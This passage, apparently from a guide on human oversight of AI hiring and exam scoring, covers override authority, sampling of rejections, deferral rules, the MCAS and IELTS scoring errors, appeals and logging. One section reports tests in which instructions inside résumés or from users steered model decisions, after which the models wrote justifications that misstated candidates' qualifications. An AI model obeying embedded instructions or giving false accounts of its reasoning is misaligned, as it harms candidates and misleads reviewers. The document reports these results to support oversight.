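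**Reviewers need authority to override the AI.** In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Employers should put that guidance in writing, with examples of reasons to override, such as a transcription error or relevant experience that the rubric doesn't mention. Reviewers shouldn't need a manager's permission to advance a candidate, or have to meet a target that makes agreeing with the AI the quickest way to finish.

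Reviewers also need to be able to fix the cause of a wrong score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for developers and users, including whether overseers can correct parsing errors and how the system logs their overrides. If Ines's recruiter could change her score but not the transcript, the wrong word would still be there for the next person who used the transcript.

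**Organisations should track how many overrides correct mistakes, as well as the override rate.** A low rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that reviewers aren't looking, and a high rate may mean that reviewers are careful or that they are guessing. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 pass/fail verdicts, 50 of which are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 50 verdicts, an override rate of 5%. If she picks them at random, she will correct two or three mistakes and spoil 47 or 48 correct verdicts, leaving about 95 wrong. If 40 of the verdicts she reverses were mistakes, only 20 will be wrong at the end.

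To tell them apart, the employer can give old cases from the validation plan deliberately wrong AI scores, mix them into the reviewers' work, and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. Twenty such cases give only a rough answer. If reviewers catch ten, their true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%, so the employer should keep adding cases over time. It should also include cases with correct scores, to see how often reviewers wrongly change them, and count overrides by group in case reviewers' own preferences are influencing their decisions.

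### Checking rejections as well as shortlists

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the AI advances 100. Recruiters who review only those 100 won't find any wrongful rejections, because those are all among the other 900.

In Britain, such a process may not count as human decision-making. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the data protection regulator, the ICO, finds that many employers using automated recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no*, a law firm's account of the report, explains that a manager who only shortlists the candidates with the highest AI scores isn't meaningfully involved. The employer can give a person a genuine role in the decision about every candidate, or accept that its decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision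 making in recruitment* (2026) expects many employers to choose the second option because they receive so many applications.

Looking at a random sample of rejections takes far less time. If 5% of the 900 rejections are wrong, 45 good candidates are among them. The chance that a random sample of 90 includes at least one is roughly:

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99

The sample would contain four or five of them on average. Checking the sample at 15 minutes per case would take 22.5 hours, compared with 225 hours for all 900.

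This assumes that the reviewer recognises every good candidate. If she recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 90%, and if she recognises one in five, it falls to about 60%. She should therefore not know that the AI rejected these people, since that might lead her to expect weak answers. The employer can mix the 90 with 30 candidates who advanced, remove the scores and shuffle the files.

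| Wrongful rejections found in the 90 | Plausible number among all 900 |
|---|---|
| 0 | up to about 30 |
| 1 | up to about 55 |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 |

These ranges assume that the reviewer recognises every good candidate in the sample. Even then, finding none doesn't show that the system is safe, and if the reviewer finds four, the good candidates outside the sample are still rejected. The employer has to decide in advance what it will do if the reviewer finds any. A sensible rule would be to put those candidates back in the process, look for a common cause, and have people review every rejection that cause could have affected. The employer has to do this before it fills the jobs, so it should sample each round of hiring as soon as the AI has finished rather than wait for a yearly review.

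The check is also useful when a person formally makes each rejection, which the evidence on delegation supports for hiring. A recruiter who confirms 900 rejections in an afternoon can't have read all the answers, and an independent review of 90 of those rejections would show how much that affected the decisions. The check doesn't replace reading every candidate's answers where the stakes require it.

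### Choosing which cases to check first

An employer can find more mistakes by having reviewers check suspicious cases first. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that estimates how much bias affected each decision and ranks the worst cases first. The top 5% of cases included 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while a random sample of the same size included 6%.

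Most of that gain came from the top of the list. The first 1% contained half of the harmed candidates, and the next 4% contained only about another 5% of them. Nearly half were further down, where a reviewer working from the top might never reach them. The method is also designed specifically to find bias, so it might not flag a misheard word.

Targeted and random checks therefore serve different purposes. An employer with time to review 135 files could take the 45 most suspicious rejections and a random 90 from all the rejections, counting any overlap in both. It should estimate the overall error rate from the random sample alone, because adding the targeted files would make the system look much worse than it is.

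### Letting the system defer

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person or to further assessment instead of deciding it. The New York University exam system does this when its graders still disagree. Deferral can also depend on whether a candidate has provided enough evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes rules for interview answers, and each rule has three criteria. For each criterion, an LLM decides whether the answer contains positive evidence, negative evidence or too little evidence, and quotes the relevant passage. Software then checks that the quotation appears in the answer.

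- **Advance** if there is verified positive evidence on all three criteria.
- **Reject** if there is verified negative evidence on at least one.
- **Defer** in every other case.

The distinction between negative and missing evidence matters because a candidate may be able to do something she didn't mention, and an ordinary score can hide that difference. Ines would have given negative evidence if she had said that repeated loading errors weren't her problem. Her unclear sentence about a preventive step is missing evidence, so these rules would defer her case, whereas the scoring system gave her a 3.

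Alsayed also added a stability check that compares three wordings of the same answer. If another AI-assisted step judges that they mean the same thing, all three must get the same decision to advance or reject. Otherwise the system defers all three.

The experiment used 540 synthetic answers about software engineering, customer support and operations, all generated by GPT-5.4 mini. Some were meant to contain good evidence, some bad evidence and some too little. Alsayed used the first 324 to develop and validate the method and the last 216 for the final test, comparing each decision with a reference decision. Coverage is the share of answers the system made a decision on. Disagreement is the share of those decisions that differed from the reference.

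| Method | Coverage | Disagreement | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from 1 to 4, deferring the middle range | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 62 |
| Positive, negative or insufficient evidence | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 16 |
| The same, with decision rules and quotation check | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) | 21 |
| The same, with stability check added | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) | 32 |

The simple average had the fewest disagreements, but mainly because it decided fewer cases. On 1,000 similar answers, it would defer about 287 to a reviewer, while the full method would defer about 148. At five minutes per answer, that is about 24 hours of review compared with 12. The simple average would produce about 14 disagreements, and the full method about 32. Whether the reduction justifies the extra review time depends on how serious a wrong decision would be, and on whether the reviewer would decide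 the deferred cases correctly.

The stability check did a poor job of picking out mistakes. It withheld 11 further decisions, of which only one had disagreed with the reference. Withholding 11 at random would have removed about half a disagreement on average. The check did better in the earlier validation round, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference. Withholding 26 at random would have caught three or four.

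All ten came from five sets of answers. In each set, the system advanced two wordings and deferred the third, so the unanimity requirement also withheld the two it had advanced. An employer could require only a majority, but it would need to test that rule on new cases first. In real use, the employer would also have to produce the alternative wordings itself, because a candidate answers only once.

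The reference decisions were AI-assisted too, and no independent experts checked them. The same family of models wrote the answers and produced most of the reference judgments, so both may contain the same mistakes. The disagreement rates therefore aren't error rates, and the ten withheld decisions weren't necessarily correct. The experiment shows how such rules trade coverage against disagreement, but employers can't use its percentages to predict results for real candidates.

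Alsayed warns that deferral isn't human oversight by itself, since it may only move an unresolved case somewhere else. Each deferred case needs a named reviewer and a deadline that falls before the places are filled, so that candidates aren't rejected by default while they wait. If evidence is missing, the reviewer should usually ask the candidate another question, because rereading an incomplete answer won't supply it. The employer should also compare deferral rates between groups, in case candidates with certain accents or disabilities wait longer for a decision.

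Even a good deferral rule misses errors that look like clear evidence. If the system had deferred Ines's case, her recruiter might have played the recording. But if the speech software had dropped a "not", Ines could have appeared to admit ignoring the problem. The quotation would have matched the transcript, and the system would have rejected her instead of deferring her case. A reviewer could then have found the mistake only by checking a sample of rejections against the recordings.

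## Handling explanations, appeals and scoring errors

Massachusetts had people re-read a sample of the essays its scoring engine marked in 2025, but it was a teacher who found that some of the scores were badly wrong. Candidates and people who know their work can spot errors that routine checks miss, if they can see the scores and have someone to report errors to.

### A zero that should have been a six

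Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that in mid-July, a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received a 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

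About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts, received wrong scores. That averages nearly ten essays per district, though the article says one or two students per district were affected. After the state education department learned of the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The department says that randomly chosen batches of scores were also checked again, and that the problem was fixed in early August. It blames a temporary technical issue, which doesn't explain much.

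The teacher could compare scores with essays because schools see some results early. According to training slides from Cognia (2025), the early data include scores for individual questions and about half of the essays in grades 3–8. Preliminary results for every student came later, and under DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025), districts had only six days in the summer holidays, from 6 to 11 August, to check them and report discrepancies.

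Crocker-Roberge suggested that re-reading 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. In late September, after the error, Massachusetts DESE updated its description of the scoring and still gave 10% as the figure for grades 3–8. That sample was probably big enough to reveal the fault, though a larger one might have helped.

### Why average agreement hides a rare fault

This is an inference from the published totals, not a finding by the state. If the 10% was a random sample of all 750,000 essays, people re-read 75,000, of which about 140, or 0.19%, had faulty scores. That is too few to change the agreement statistics enough for anyone to investigate. If people and the engine normally give identical scores to 70% of essays, the fault would have lowered that figure to 69.87%. In the earlier example with a kappa of 0.75, faulty scores that were each three points off would lower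 kappa to 0.74.

Counting extreme disagreements works much better. Suppose a person and the engine normally differ by four points or more on one essay in 10,000, which is seven or eight in the sample. If half of the faulty scores were that far off, the count would rise to nearly 80. A senior marker could read them all in a few days, and even one might be enough to reveal the fault, as it was in Lowell.

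Faulty scores may also cluster. If all 1,400 came from one batch of 5,000 essays, people would have re-read about 500 essays from that batch, and agreement within it would have dropped from 70% to about 50%. But the monitor would detect that drop only if it grouped the scores by something related to the cause. Grouping by district would have shown almost nothing, because the sample contained only about one faulty essay for each affected district. Grouping by processing batch, question and software version makes more sense, as does looking at schools or depots separately.

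The scores may also have gone wrong after the engine produced them, for example during a transfer between systems. Human raters who compared their own scores with the engine's original ones would then have found nothing unusual. The check should therefore use the score the candidate receives.

### Two years of wrong test results

The International English Language Testing System (IELTS), which people take for visas and university entrance, had a fault of this kind from August 2023 to September 2025. In June 2026 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, fined Cambridge English £875,000 for the marking errors. They affected about 1.2% of nearly 7.8 million tests, over six times the share in Massachusetts, and 62,794 people received wrong results. Cambridge English discovered the errors only when it updated its error-monitoring system.

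The marking software compared what candidates typed with a list of correct answers and used no machine learning. According to Ofqual's *Notice of a monetary penalty in respect of Cambridge English*, one fault put answer keys in the wrong order as they passed between two systems. The other was that the software sometimes failed to ignore accents and umlauts. An AI judge depends on the same kind of surrounding software, so testing only the model would miss such faults.

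A lack of complaints is weak evidence that scores are right, because candidates who doubt a score may still assume the system is correct. Tuoi Tre News' *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test takers in Vietnam* describes a man who took IELTS in May 2024 and received 7.0 for reading, well below what he expected. He assumed that the system couldn't be wrong, but his score was later corrected to 8.5.

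An organisation can look for such faults by running 20 stored cases with known scores alongside every batch, through every step from upload to the result a candidate would see. If a fault affects 28% of a batch, as with the 1,400 essays out of 5,000, the chance that it misses all 20 cases is about 0.1%. But if a fault affects 0.19% of cases at random, it will affect any of the 20 less than 4% of the time, so the blind human checks are still necessary. The stored cases should include awkward material, such as accented letters, long silences and very short answers.

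### What Texas learned from appeals

The best data on appeals come from Texas. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that schools requested 2,758 rescores of written answers on the state reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to superintendents and the press publicizing rescoring. The increase is therefore not evidence that scoring got worse.

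People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, or about 21% of the number of requests. That was twice as many increases as in 2025, but the success rate fell from roughly 30% as more schools requested rescoring. Computers had given 58% of the scores that rose, and people the other 42%. Since people review only about a quarter of the scores, theirs seem to be over-represented among the corrections. This is a good reason not to blame the engine for every successful appeal, but it doesn't show that the engine marks better, because people may get the harder essays and schools choose which tests to submit.

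A longer version of the same story, San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), adds that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. Neither 21% nor 0.5% is the error rate, because schools pick the tests that look most likely to rise and nobody rescored most of the others. Some increases also reflect ordinary disagreement between markers. If two equally strict markers differ by a point on half of the essays, the second will give a higher score on a quarter of all the essays, even though neither has made a mistake. To estimate the error rate, the state could mix a random sample of tests that nobody appealed in with the appealed ones.

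Texas also corrects scores without waiting for appeals. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that an annual expert review gave about 27,200 students extra credit for short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase. This was 1.7% of the exams reviewed and about twice the number of scores raised on appeal. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers.

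### What a useful explanation contains

A candidate can't make a sensible appeal unless she knows what the judgment was based on. Where the law gives her a right to an explanation, a vague one may be of no use to her. Ines's employer could have sent her this:

| Part of the explanation | What Ines would read |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Problem-solving: 3 out of 5. A 5 requires removing the cause and showing that the problem didn't come back. |
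| Evidence | "Painted a colour on each day", with a link to that moment in the recording |
| Cut-off | 14 out of 20. Your total was 13. |
| What would change the result | A clear preventive step would have raised this score to 5 and your total to 15. |

She would have spotted the wrong word immediately.

To find out what would change the result, the employer should change the evidence and score the answer again several times, rather than ask the model to guess. Tests by Roy and colleagues show how misleading a guess could be. For one software engineering job that required both database and automated testing skills, removing evidence of database skills from a résumé lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 20 points, but removing evidence of automated testing lowered it by only about 4. Removing the evidence of testing raised DeepSeek's score by about 2 points, which could be chance. A candidate who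 heard only that she lacked two required skills wouldn't know that lacking one had lowered her score about five times as much as lacking the other.

### Reasons that don't fit the decision

An LLM's reasons can also contradict its decision or the candidate's résumé. Roy and colleagues looked for such contradictions in their manipulation tests, where an instruction from the user or in the résumé specified which decision to make. They examined 2,191 cases in which the model had originally made the opposite decision.

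| After the attempted manipulation | Cases with a new problem in the justification |
|---|---|
| Decision reversed | 93 of 93 |
| Decision unchanged | 8 of 2,098 (0.4%) |

In one example, the model changed its decision from reject to shortlist, marked the required qualifications as "met" instead of "not met", and wrote an explanation to match. In another, it rejected a candidate but gave reasons for shortlisting them.

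If neither the evidence nor the permissions have changed, almost any justification for the opposite decision has to misstate something, so the 93 out of 93 is less surprising than it looks. But it means a recruiter can't take a fluent explanation as a sign that nobody tampered with the result. The eight other cases, all from MiniMax and DeepSeek, also matter because an employer that checked only the decisions would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

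The table counts only new problems, so it doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. This kind of test also can't show whether a consistent explanation describes how the model reached its decision. An employer should therefore give candidates reasons that a person can check against the recording and the rubric. Software can check the quotations and totals and send any contradiction to a person.

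### An appeal procedure

Rejected job applicants, unlike most exam candidates, usually don't see their scores. In Lowell, someone who knew the pupils had both the essays and the scores, and the state fixed the fault within weeks. An employer has to deliberately arrange for someone to see both the applicants' answers and their scores, so that they can spot errors.

1. Send each rejected candidate her scores, the explanation and the transcript, and let her play the recording. Schools should also give teachers access, because they know what their pupils can normally do.
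2. Set a deadline that leaves time to change the outcome. When Dallas schools appealed in 2025, the new results arrived weeks after the school year had ended, according to the Longview News-Journal, and some students spent those weeks thinking they had failed. An employer could allow five working days for appeals and three for answers, and keep the places open until then.
3. Give the case to a person who has not seen the AI's score or reasons. She should score the recording before she reads the candidate's objection, and her judgment should replace the AI's.
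4. Tell the candidate the new score and what went wrong, if anything did. If the score stays the same, the reviewer should explain it in her own words.

Appeals should be free. Dallas paid $50 for each unsuccessful request, and at that rate the unsuccessful requests of 2026 would have cost Texas schools roughly $2.6 million. A fee discourages hopeless appeals, but it also discourages good ones from people who couldn't afford to pay it if they lost.

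Even free appeals favour confident candidates. Someone who appeals gets a second chance at a lucky score, while an equally good candidate who accepts her rejection doesn't. The employer can reduce this advantage by having human reviewers check every candidate just below the cut-off, whether or not they appeal.

Reviewing appeals is manageable. In Ines's case, 171 of the 212 candidates missed the cut-off. If one in ten of them appealed and each case took 15 minutes, a reviewer would need a little over four hours. By comparison, Texas officials estimate that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, Menchaca reports.

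### Correcting everyone the fault affected

If Ines appeals and wins, changing her score to 15 corrects only her case. The speech software may have misheard other candidates on the same noisy phone line, and those wrongly placed below the cut-off may not have complained. The employer should run all 212 recordings through different speech software, have a person listen to the passages where the two transcripts differ, and rescore every candidate whose transcribed answer changes.

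IELTS eventually corrected everyone's results. IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026) reports that 20,602 overall scores went up and 1,115 went down. Everyone affected could have a refund or a resit, but only 26,246 people, about 42% of those affected, asked for and received a refund. Many people will not get a remedy they have to claim, so the organisation should correct the results itself and notify those affected.

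Lowering a mistakenly high score is reasonable when universities and governments rely on the certificate. An employer that advanced someone by mistake should usually let her continue, because she did nothing wrong and the next stage will test her anyway.

Some of the harm from wrong results is hard to find afterwards. For example, someone who saw a low score and never applied to a university would not appear in its records. IELTS upheld 24 of 270 complaints, 19 of them about missed opportunities. Camden (2026) reports in *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* that wrong results affected visa eligibility in four cases, and that all four people later retook the test and qualified. Ofqual found no evidence of wider material harm from organisations relying on the results, but acknowledged that the data were limited. Cambridge English has spent more than £6 million on putting things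 right, or about £100 for each person with a wrong result.

### What to log

For each candidate, the employer should keep:

- the recording and the transcript
- the versions of the speech software, model, prompt and rubric, and the cut-off
- the score from every run, including any it didn't use, and the model's reasons
- the time and processing batch
- any change that a person made, with her name and reason
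- the result that the candidate received.

An employer that finds one bad score can use this log to look up everyone else scored by the same version or in the same batch. Without the log, it may have to rescore all candidates, or may be unable to rescore any.

Roy and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence, the assessment, any authorised exception and the decision separate. If a manager waives the forklift licence requirement for a candidate, the record should state that she waived it, not that the candidate has a licence. Otherwise the next reviewer can't tell a legitimate exception from a mistake. Whether such records help reviewers catch more errors is still untested.

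The log also has to be kept for longer than the six-month minimum in EU law, which would not have covered the first 18 months of the IELTS fault. But recordings of rejected candidates are sensitive, so an employer might delete most of them once any dispute is over and, if data protection law allows, keep a small random sample for longer.

### What to retest after a change

The employer should repeat the relevant tests before a change affects real candidates, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

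| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, including an update by the vendor | Score the fixed set of human-scored cases, compare who passes, and repeat the consistency, name-swap and embedded-instruction tests |
| The prompt or rubric | The same tests, with fresh cases if someone used the old ones to improve the wording |
| The score format or cut-off | Compare who passes under the old and new rules, and check both against human judgments |
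| Speech software or a link between systems | Run the stored cases from the recording to the final result |
| Users' permissions | The test of staff requests |
| The candidate pool | Have people blind-score a random sample of the new candidates |

A change in the candidate pool is the easiest to overlook because the system itself hasn't changed, and it can look like a scoring fault. When Texas introduced its scoring engine in December 2023, more students got zeros for their writing, and critics blamed the computer. Officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam. Having people rescore a random sample of those zeros, without seeing the original scores, would have been a direct way to settle the argument.

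An employer needs both the fixed cases and a new human-scored sample to work out why average scores have changed. Suppose Ines's employer opens a depot in another region, and the average score there is 11, compared with 13 at the old one. If the fixed cases still get their usual scores, the model probably hasn't changed. Two experts then score 100 of the new interviews from the recordings. If the experts' scores also average about 11, the new applicants may simply have less experience. If the experts' scores average 13, the system is scoring the new applicants too low, and the employer should stop using its scores there until it finds out why.
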